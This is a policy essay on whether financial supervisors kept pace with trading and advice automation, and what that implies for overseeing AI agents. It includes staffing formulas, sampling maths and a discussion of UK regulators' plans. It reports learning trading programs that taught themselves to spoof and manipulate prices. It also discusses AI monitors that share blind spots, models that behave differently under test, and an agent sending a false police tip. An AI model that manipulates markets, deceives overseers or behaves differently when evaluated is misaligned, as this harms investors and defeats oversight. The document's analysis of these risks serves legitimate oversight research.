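| Robo-advice | Not reached after 15 years | Almost nothing: it follows fixed rules | 6 years from launch to guidance; none if counted from 10% use | Hidden costs for Schwab's clients; wash sales at Wealthfront |

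### Did autonomy outrun supervision?

The programs that automated finance often spread quickly, but most of them decide very little. A matching engine has less discretion than the human specialist it replaced, and a robo-adviser follows a table of target allocations and rebalances when holdings drift past a set threshold. The comparison with AI agents fits fast trading programs best, because they choose the price and timing of every order and they spread while the SEC's staff was shrinking slightly.

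Supervisory capacity was just as uneven. Supervisors often had the legal powers they needed but lacked the records to use them well. The main laws on lending and advice were already decades old when the programs arrived, but supervisors didn't get records of what the programs were doing until decades later.

Azzutti, a lecturer in law and technology, takes a harsher view in *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*. Azzutti compares the dates of new trading technology with those of new rules and concludes that financial regulation has "consistently trailed behind", but concedes that the comparison is somewhat simplistic. It describes trading fairly well but would not describe the main law on lending.

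Dan Berkovitz, a former CFTC commissioner, argued at a 2025 forum that trading rules came late because Congress rarely has the will to legislate ahead of a problem, "but after a crisis, there's motivation". The quotation comes from *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI*, an account by the software company Norm Ai of its own event. If Berkovitz is right, harm that builds up slowly is the most likely to go without a rule, because it never causes a sudden crisis.

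### Did the gap cause harm?

People use the crash of May 2010 to support opposite conclusions. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) cites it as an example of how vulnerable automated markets are to cascading failures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite it as a good example of regulation working, because new curbs such as circuit breakers followed. They leave out that the exchanges had had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988. The new ones were for single shares, and the need for them became clear only after the crash.

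Crashes attract more attention than small savings on millions of trades. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews the early research on ordinary trading and finds it largely favourable. Algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative, and fast traders tended to trade against temporary pricing errors. Traders exchanged 5.9 billion NYSE-listed shares a day in 2009. If, hypothetically, automation saved investors a tenth of a cent a share on half of that volume, they would have saved about $740 million that year, well above what Knight Capital lost.

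But people forget quiet harms too. Aldridge describes research on the London Stock Exchange that measured races to trade at a slower firm's outdated price, using records of failed orders as well as completed ones. The races were frequent, lasted microseconds and accounted for a substantial share of trading. Investors pay for them through wider spreads, although no single race costs anyone enough to complain about. A small bias in a lending program can go unnoticed for much the same reason. People who remember mainly sudden harms therefore exaggerate their importance, but may not overestimate the total amount of harm.

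The famous failures are also hard to blame on late supervision. Knight broke a rule that was already in force. A consolidated audit trail would have let regulators explain the 2010 crash months earlier, but it would not have prevented the crash. Price bands, however, would have prevented that day's trades at one cent a share. The clearest evidence that late supervision did harm comes from robo-advice, where Schwab advertised its service misleadingly for more than three years and a routine test could have exposed Wealthfront's broken promise.

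A fairer test would compare similar markets that had different rules. Since January 2018, the European Union has applied requirements much like those the CFTC abandoned to algorithmic trading firms. Counting how often firms' programs have malfunctioned in the EU and the United States since then would show more about the value of early rules than another account of the May 2010 flash crash.

### Programs that learned to manipulate

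Trading programs are a reasonable model for autonomous agents in general. They act without approval, compete with one another and operate under laws that assume a human trader with intentions. As they improve, they can make more of the decisions, from when to place an order to which strategy to use, and the law has to settle who is responsible for each one. Programs that learn their strategies by trial and error are the most instructive for this comparison.

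*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulated a stock exchange with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that used the order book to predict prices. Byrd first wrote a program to spoof this market, and it made money at the fast traders' expense. Byrd then replaced it with a program that learned from experience and had profit as its only goal. The new program could buy, sell, place a bid slightly below the market price, move that bid or cancel it. It learned by itself to spoof using these ordinary actions, because spoofing made the most money.

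Byrd also found a way to discourage it. A separate program, trained on examples from the hand-written spoofer, gave each run of twenty actions a score from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to spoofing. Byrd used the score to make suspicious actions less likely and to shrink the learning program's reward for a profitable sale:

reward = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

A $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counts as only $10. With this guidance, the learning program stayed profitable but gave up the extra money it could have made by spoofing. The method depends on labelled examples, so it can suppress known tricks but not new ones.

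A second set of experiments involved a scheme that is harder to notice. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes programs that traded shares while holding a contract whose value depended on the shares' volume-weighted average price. Suppose the contract is to sell a million shares at that average. If a program loses $20,000 by buying heavily at high prices but raises the average by five cents, it gains $50,000 on the contract and is $30,000 ahead. Rauterberg and coauthors trained programs with two learning methods, telling them only to maximise profit, and both methods produced this behaviour.

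The other traders in the simulated market gained overall because the program overpaid. Outsiders whose contracts used the same average lost money. Traders who held no such contract had no reason to report the program, so a regulator that relied on complaints might never hear of the scheme.

American law on manipulation generally requires proof of intent. In the Coscia case, prosecutors could call the programmer to testify about the software's purpose, but the programmer of a learning system could truthfully say that its only instruction was to make money. The CFTC has also said that merely reckless trading is not spoofing, so Byrd thinks a program that learned to spoof by accident might break no rule. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 would close much of this gap by making anyone who deployed an AI liable for its violations of securities law unless they had taken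 reasonable steps to prevent them.

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, call existing safeguards obsolete and "perilously inadequate". That is fair for rules that depend on intent, but not for price bands and exposure limits, which would stop a strategy learned by a machine as readily as one written by a person.

Agents built on language models learn mostly from text, so experiments on programs that learn by trading may not predict their behaviour. Double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post prices, offer a more direct comparison. Human traders in these auctions soon make nearly all the trades worth making. According to research that Aldridge reviews, programs that bid at random do almost as well if a rule stops them from trading at a loss. This suggests that good market rules can replace much of the supervision, whatever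 the traders are like. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents converged on the competitive price less well than markets of people, so rules that work for both humans and random bidders may not be enough for these agents.

### More tasks and fewer checkpoints

Most of the older programs did one job. An examiner can check a matching engine's trades against the exchange's rules, for example, and find every mistake. Gong thinks the main change is the scope of automation, because agents link steps that separate programs and people used to handle. An agent that can choose among 20 kinds of action at each of ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences. Most would be pointless, but no tester can try them all, and the harmful ones may consist entirely of permitted actions.

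The comparison with finance holds best for agents that trade shares, because they still have to send their orders through a broker. The automatic limit that could have stopped Knight's forgotten function within a second would stop an agent just as fast. The comparison is much weaker for agents that send emails, fill in forms or browse the web, because no single gateway handles all of those actions. For example, the false tip about unsolved murders that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police did not go through anything like a broker.

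Payments fall somewhere in between. Existing payment rules assume that a person approves each transaction, according to the review Mills led for the FCA, but payment firms are developing spending limits and digital tokens that identify an agent and the customer who authorised it. If merchants and banks start requiring these tokens, they could become a control point like the broker's gateway. But an agent that only persuades someone to move their pension would still bypass it.

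Finance took a long time to make orders traceable to the people behind them. Public order data are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether two orders came from the same trader, which is partly why Byrd had to simulate a market. Regulators can now trace share orders to a customer, but the audit trail they use was not completed until 2024. A broker will know which customer an AI agent works for, but not necessarily which model it runs on or what the customer asked it to do. On the open web, a site may not know that its visitor is an agent.

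Most losses in these financial cases were monetary, and a firm can repay money. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the 2010 crash, and Schwab's subsidiaries paid $187 million. An AI agent can also publish a confidential document or delete the only copy of a file, and no payment fully reverses either action. How much of an agent's work is reversible depends partly on its designers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making actions easy to undo, and Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks first.

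Agents are easier to supervise in one respect. Their instructions are often in plain English, so an examiner who can't read source code can at least see what the customer asked for. Nearly every other difference makes the overseer's job harder. The controls that worked in finance will therefore be harder to copy, but the warning from finance largely holds, since financial supervisors fell behind even with narrower programs and better checkpoints.

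### Is autonomy rising faster?

The length of software tasks that agents can finish has been doubling about every four months, but this measures only their ability. Nobody has published data over time on how often financial firms and their customers let agents act without approval, so the claim that autonomy is rising faster than it did when finance was automated is still unproven.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reason to expect a long delay between AI becoming able to do a task and being used for it. A new AI method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their procedures around it. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, and the limits are tighter where mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting insurance risks, and found that most relied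 on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

Trading in NYSE-listed shares fits this account for 37 years, but then most of the remaining work moved to computers in about three years. Slow institutions give supervisors time, but that time can end suddenly. For an agent that already has access to a brokerage account, the last obstacle to automation may be a setting the customer can switch off.

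*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later paper by the same two authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges another limit to their argument, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Sarao worked from a house in west London and needed only a modified program. A manipulator with a capable agent could therefore do damage even while agents' share of trading was close to zero.

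*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about its thesis, because the thesis is about how AI is used. It also describes plans for an early-warning system to detect when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, and says this would challenge the thesis much more strongly. Evidence on use should count for more than evidence on capability. The Bank of England and FCA found that 2% of AI uses in finance were fully autonomous in 2024. If the share of loans or trades that agents decide alone rose from 2% to 20% in about two and a half years, it would be growing as fast as automatic matching did after 2006, and slow diffusion would be a poor description of finance.

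### Are the present rules enough?

Breeden told a central bankers' conference in June 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person was unlikely to be able to approve everything agents do. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a customer needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take an hour and forty minutes a day. Few people would use such a service, and those who did would soon approve actions without reading them.

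Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much less worried about the pace of change, agree with Breeden on this. They expect a firm that insists on approving every action either to start approving them without real scrutiny or to lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access its task requires. They also think control will be easier if AI does not become much better than people at persuasion, and they predicted that it would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, but the result is a reason to doubt that requiring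 customers' approval will protect them much from an agent that argues for its own proposal.

Breeden also worries that many agents could react alike to the same event and worsen a market fall. *Agentic Trading* (2026) gives a possible cause: agents trained on similar data may settle on similar strategies. This is plausible, since portfolio insurers followed similar strategies in 1987 with far simpler models. But the evidence so far is mixed, because leading models made very different decisions in recent trading contests. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features of agents cause herding. If agents from different developers continued to trade differently under stress, Breeden would have less reason to consider a market-wide kill switch for AI. If human reviewers kept catching planted errors at the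 speed agents work, the case against relying on human approval would also weaken.

Mills seems to disagree with Breeden, concluding that the current framework "does not need to be replaced". Senior managers' responsibility and the duty to seek good outcomes for customers apply whatever technology a firm uses. No firm that responded to the review asked to change the system of managers' responsibility. Two law firms read the review in much the same way. A&O Shearman expects both duties to remain, with some clarification for autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026), and CMS calls the framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain (*The Mills Review*, 2026).

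Mills finds the rules sound where AI supports human decisions, but expects strain, and in places "structural mismatch", as people move from approving actions to observing them. Customers may not understand the thousands of small decisions an agent makes over several months, and permission they gave once may not cover all of them. Mills and Breeden therefore disagree mainly about how soon the rules will stop fitting. Mills wants the FCA to track consumers' reliance on AI, evidence of harm and movement towards full autonomy. If an agent harmed many customers and no firm or manager had broken a duty, that should be enough to show that the present framework is inadequate.

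Bonabi (2026), a regulatory lawyer who sells an AI compliance product, gives the firmest defence of existing duties in *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance*. Bonabi observes that retail traders have connected automated programs to their brokers for decades, and argues that AI changes only how customers express their instructions, in plain English instead of code. Bonabi would approve an AI trading product if the firm could reconstruct every trade, from the customer's request through the AI's interpretation to the final order.

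This works well for a request to buy 100 shares at no more than $20, but badly for a request to reduce risk before the election, because the agent then has to decide what counts as risk and what to sell. Bonabi accepts that products become harder to regulate as they move towards advice and discretion, and asks what a firm would do if identical prompts began to produce different results, a question few buyers of older trading programs had to ask. Regulators could test Bonabi's view by sampling disputed trades. If firms can usually explain the trades from their records, existing duties may be enough for simple orders. If they often can't, better governance is not making up for the missing rules.

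Azzutti thinks European trading rules are too weak even for today's programs. Azzutti found that the EU AI Act sets more detailed requirements for developers of high-risk AI than MiFID II sets for firms that use trading algorithms, covering risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight. Azzutti proposes extending the AI Act's approach to trading, and ranking trading systems by their methods, their capability and how much depends on them.

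The comparison shows real gaps, but it compares duties on users with duties on developers. A longer list of duties also does not necessarily give more protection, as Knight's failure showed. MiFID II has applied since 2018, whereas the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Azzutti's case would be much stronger if firms that already documented and tested their systems to the AI Act's standard had fewer failures than firms that met only MiFID II's. If there were no difference, hiring inspectors would probably help more than adding requirements.

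### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if every premise were true, the argument would also have to assume that the burden of early oversight is smaller than the harm it prevents. Early rules can target the wrong things. Critics of the SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive analytics complained that it could have covered a spreadsheet, and the agency withdrew it. Records of what agents do, and reliable ways to identify them, are a safer early investment because supervisors will need them under almost any later rule. In finance they took the longest to put in place, and they are expensive, as the audit trail's budget showed. But without them, an SEC team took months to reconstruct events in 2010.

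Overseers can also write a rule without first settling how fast agents will spread. Regulation ATS, the SEC's 1998 rule for trading systems outside the exchanges, gave small systems light duties and added more as their market share grew. A similar rule for agents could tie a firm's duties to the number of actions its agents take without approval, or to the amount of money the agents control. If agents spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, few firms will reach the higher thresholds and the rule will cost little. The duties will already be in force if use grows quickly instead.

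## How fast oversight of AI agents would have to grow

A rule with thresholds settles which firms owe which duties, but someone still has to check what their agents do. The amount of checking follows from a short formula:

reviewers needed = actions × share reviewed × time per review ÷ each reviewer's working time

Suppose a broker has 5,000 customers, each with an agent that takes 200 actions a day, for a total of a million. The broker reviews 1% of these actions, each review takes 30 seconds, and a reviewer can do six hours of reviews a day. The 10,000 daily reviews take about 83 hours, so the broker needs 14 reviewers. Reviewing every action would take almost 1,400 reviewers.

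### When actions grow faster than staff

Daily trades in NYSE-listed shares rose 7.6-fold from 2005 to 2009, doubling about every 16 months. Suppose a supervisor's staff could review every trade at the start and grew by 5% a year. After four years of 16-month doublings, the supervisor would have 22% more staff but eight times as many trades, so its staff could review only about 15% of them. No supervisor ever read every trade, but the SEC's staff shrank slightly in those years, so the real decline was probably steeper.

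Nobody publishes a similar count for AI agents. METR's four-month doubling time applies to the length of tasks, not the number of actions, so the last row of this table is an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Actions double every | Yearly staff growth needed to keep up | Share reviewed after one year, with 5% staff growth | After four years | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
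| 16 months | 68% | 62% | 15% | 4 years |
| 8 months | 183% | 37% | 2% | 2 years |
| 4 months | 700% | 13% | 0.03% | 1 year |

At the fastest pace, the broker would need about 57,000 reviewers after four years to go on checking 1% of actions. That is 14 times the SEC's whole staff. Growth like that would almost certainly hit a ceiling first, and the other assumptions are fragile too:

| Assumption | What would break it | Effect |
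|---|---|---|
| Actions double at a steady pace | Uptake nears its ceiling, or an obstacle disappears, as in New York in 2006 | Fewer reviewers needed, or suddenly many more |
| Every review takes the same time | Agents take on longer tasks, or better records speed up checking | More reviewers, or fewer |
| Every action deserves an equal chance of review | Most actions are harmless, such as opening a web page | Fewer reviewers |
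| Reviewers stay attentive | They start approving actions without reading them | The reviews become worthless |
| Staff grow by 5% a year | Budget cuts like those at the SEC and CFTC | The share reviewed falls faster |

METR's measure may be more relevant to how long each review takes than to how many actions agents take. Suppose checking a task takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, so a 10-hour task takes an hour to check. If the length of task an agent can handle doubles every four months, after a year it can do 80-hour tasks, which each take eight hours to check. A firm that always gave its agents the longest tasks they could handle would then need eight times as many reviewers to check the same number of tasks.

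### How long a delay supervisors can afford

A supervisor who takes four years to write a rule will find that an activity doubling every 16 months has grown eightfold in the meantime. An activity that doubles every four months grows that much in one year. To allow the same growth, the delay has to shrink in proportion:

new delay = old delay × new doubling time ÷ old doubling time

This conversion holds growth constant, but that doesn't ensure people are safe. Four years may have been too long even for share trading, since regulators needed 148 days to explain the crash of May 2010. If trading had been doubling every four months, it would have more than doubled between the crash and their report.

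An activity's starting share of a market matters as much as how fast it grows. Three doublings can take that share from 0.01% to 0.08%, which hardly anyone would notice, or from 10% to 80%. Growing from 0.5% to 10% takes about 17 months at the fast pace and almost six years at the slow one.

The best recent measure of that level comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Some 46% had agents that could act within preset rules, 22% had agents that needed a person's approval only for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive jobs such as executing trades or starting payments.

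Two percent of 105 firms is two firms, so one more firm would raise the figure by half. The 2024 survey's figure was also 2%, but it was a share of AI uses rather than firms, so the two figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

In the survey, 94% of firms had written policies or principles on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Since 80% had agents, at least three in ten must have had agents without ongoing monitoring.

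### What British and international supervisors are doing

In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a charge from Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It cited its scenario analysis, simulations and work with other countries (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In Project Logos, one of the Bank's herding simulations, AI agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

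The Bank's reply is fair with regard to research. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged in April and again in November that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened that system. This leaves time for experiments, and running them is sensible. But a simulation does not give anyone the data to find a faulty agent or the power to halt it.

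Parliament had a stronger complaint about the finance ministry. Britain already has a legal regime for supervising outside companies that the financial system depends on, so the lag is in using it. By April, the ministry had not committed to bringing the big AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the regime's powers were "sitting unused". A minister expected the first decisions during the year.

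The FCA published its page on agents in November, most of a year after the time when its chief data officer had expected consumer products to arrive. With a doubling time of four months, this delay would use up nearly all of the one-year allowance. It probably did little harm, because so few highly autonomous agents were in use.

According to the page, firms are responsible even for AI that another company built. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) says firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls those systems need in real time and under stress. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology providers. Technology companies may need authorisation themselves. A product can also come under regulation later as its maker adds functions (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for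 agentic AI*, 2026). For example, an app that only compares loans might start arranging them after an update, so a single check at launch is not enough.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on responsible AI adoption on 10 June 2026. According to Business Quarter, it covers 12 practices in areas including management oversight, testing and incidents. The board cannot make law, so national supervisors would have to enforce the practices.

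### What a sample can find

None of these plans supplies thousands of reviewers, so supervisors need methods whose workload grows more slowly than the number of actions. Sampling takes the least work. If reviewers check *n* actions at random and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Checking 3,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours, and finding no faults would put the limit at about 0.1%, whether the agents took a million actions or a billion.

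Detecting common faults requires much smaller samples. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the Wealthfront accounts that used its tax-loss service. An examiner who checked ten of those accounts at random would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one with a wash sale.

However, a low fault rate can still mean many faults. At a rate of 0.1%, the broker's agents take 1,000 faulty actions a day, and they would take 8,000 after a year in which their activity doubled every four months. To get back to 1,000, the broker would have to cut the rate to 0.0125%, and confirming that rate would take a sample of 24,000 actions with no faults. A firm that wants to cap the number of faults therefore has to increase its sample as fast as its agents' activity grows.

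Sampling is also poor protection against a single disastrous action, and it finds problems only afterwards, which is too late for a firm like Knight Capital. It won't reveal an error the reviewer can't recognise, such as a plausible but wrong debt figure in a research note.

### Limits, identities and logs

A computer can compare every action with a limit, so checking more actions takes more computing power but hardly any more staff. The FCA wants clear limits on agents, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The FCA's guidance for consumers describes both approving each transaction and letting an agent work within limits set in advance.

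Those limits have to cover totals, because an agent that may pay up to £500 at a time without approval can spend £100,000 a day by making 200 payments. False alarms can also bring back the staffing problem. If a limit stops one action in a thousand and a person spends five minutes investigating each, the broker's million actions create 83 hours of work, which again takes 14 people. A firm can avoid this work by refusing the action and waiting for the customer to complain, but that is reasonable only where refusal does little harm.

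A bank also needs to know whose agent it is dealing with. The Financial Policy Committee says institutions will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The FCA asks firms to prepare for the same questions and to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. Some institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

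Mills recommends that each agent carry a mandate that others can verify, with a defined scope, limits and a way to revoke it. In his review, he would develop standards for these mandates through Open Finance, a British programme for sharing data on savings, investments and pensions. He concedes that Open Finance may mature more slowly than firms adopt AI.

Supervisors might avoid that delay by first requiring a simple mark on every transaction an agent starts, and adding the detailed mandate later. In the United States, CME Group's label for automated futures orders was producing useful figures years before the consolidated audit trail was finished. The mark would show how fast agents were spreading, which nobody can measure at present, though it would not explain what went wrong.

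Full logs mainly make each review faster, because investigators don't have to piece together records from different sources, as the SEC had to after the 2010 crash. But storing and searching the logs can cost far more than planned, as happened with the audit trail.

### Supervisors with agents of their own

The most ambitious plan for saving staff time is the "agentic supervisory model" that Mills proposes for the FCA. Today a firm works out what a rule requires, gathers evidence, submits a report and answers follow-up questions. Under the proposal, the FCA's agents would sort these reports, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and track unresolved problems. Other tools would monitor outcomes across many firms in nearly real time.

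A regulator that monitors many firms together can detect harm that each firm would miss. Suppose 40 lenders use the same model, and an update makes it wrongly refuse five more applicants a week at each lender. Each lender would attribute its five extra refusals to chance, but a regulator with results from all 40 would see 200 extra refusals a week.

Mills would let the FCA's agents recommend actions or prepare them for approval, but human supervisors would make the decisions. This protects firms from an unaccountable program but creates a new bottleneck. If the agents prepared 200 requests for information a day and a supervisor needed 15 minutes to judge each, the FCA would need eight people just to approve them. Under pressure, those people could start approving requests without properly checking them.

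The model also depends on firms supplying timely, structured data, and smaller firms may need simpler systems and more time. Mills leaves open whether all the data must be machine-readable. The FCA's board and executives decide whether to adopt the proposals, which are only recommendations.

Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that other supervisors already use AI to monitor exposures and communication. The SEC's success with MIDAS is encouraging for this kind of screening. Breeden suggests that central banks could build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a computer model for testing what might go wrong.

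### When the monitor and the agent share a blind spot

An AI monitor may fail in the same way as the agents it watches, particularly if both run on the same model. Suppose 1% of the broker's million daily actions contain an error and a monitor misses one error in ten. If the misses are random, 1,000 of the 10,000 errors get through. But if 30% of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 3,700 get through.

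| | Errors missed if misses are random | Errors missed with a 30% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| Two monitors | 100 | 3,070 |

A second monitor that misses the same kinds of errors as the first adds very little, but a firm that assumed the two were independent would expect it to catch nine-tenths of the errors the first one missed.

The 30% is invented, but firms do depend on a small group of suppliers. In the British survey, other companies had supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, and three providers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on the *Financial Times*. Firms that use the same model could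 share its blind spots, and a supervisor that bought its monitor from the same developer would run the same risk. Sharing only a cloud provider doesn't create this problem.

A supervisor can reduce the danger by choosing a monitor from a different developer, though models trained on similar text will never be fully independent. It can also keep plain numerical limits, such as spending caps, which don't depend on a model's judgment. To measure the problem, it can have people check a random sample of the actions the monitor passed. In a sample of 3,000, they should find about three errors if the misses are random and about 11 if the blind spot exists.

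That check works only if people can recognise the errors. Planting known errors avoids this problem, but a monitor might do well on them because they look planted. Breeden points to evidence that some models behave differently in tests.

The objection is a good reason not to trust a monitor's own record of success, but a weaker reason to do without the monitor. Even with the shared blind spot, the monitor in the example catches 6,300 errors a day that would otherwise get through.

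### Evaluators inside an AI company

Supervisors can also examine the model behind the agents. One model may run millions of agents, and new models appear far less often than agents act. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, few enough that a modest staff of specialists could follow them. Their findings would not cover all of an agent's behavior, because a model can behave differently depending on the tools and instructions a firm gives it.

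In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

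Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot make its examiners leave, and their agency can order it to stop a risky practice, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

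METR is also limited in what it can publish. Its first assessment under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still give its overall conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Bank examiners also withhold information from the public, but they report to a government agency that sees the full evidence and can act on it. The arrangement at Anthropic would be much closer to bank supervision if a public body received the unredacted report.

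Money may be less of an obstacle. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, about a fifth of the budget the SEC requested for fiscal 2027. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The exchanges' long delays with the audit trail suggest that it is risky to let companies design and pay for their own supervision.

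### Slowing deployment

Slower deployment reduces the amount of work to oversee. If agents' actions doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold, and supervisors would have two years instead of one before reaching that eightfold growth.

凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Nothing obliges them to keep this limit, and a firm that sees a rival profit from autonomous trading may quickly drop it.

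Supervisors could make the pace at which agents gain authority depend on their own readiness. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop alongside that authority. Supervisors could, for example, let a firm raise its agents' spending limit only after reviewers had checked 3,000 randomly chosen actions at the current limit and found no serious fault. A firm that wanted to move faster would have to pay for more checking.

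Delaying the use of agents could deprive customers of large benefits. Mills estimates that British savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If agents could earn them one percentage point more, each year of delay would cost savers £3 billion. But agents that move savings quickly could also drain a bank quickly, and the Financial Policy Committee warns that they might leave less time to respond to withdrawals. A limit that rises in steps would give savers some of the benefit while supervisors learned how agents behave when many of them move money at once.
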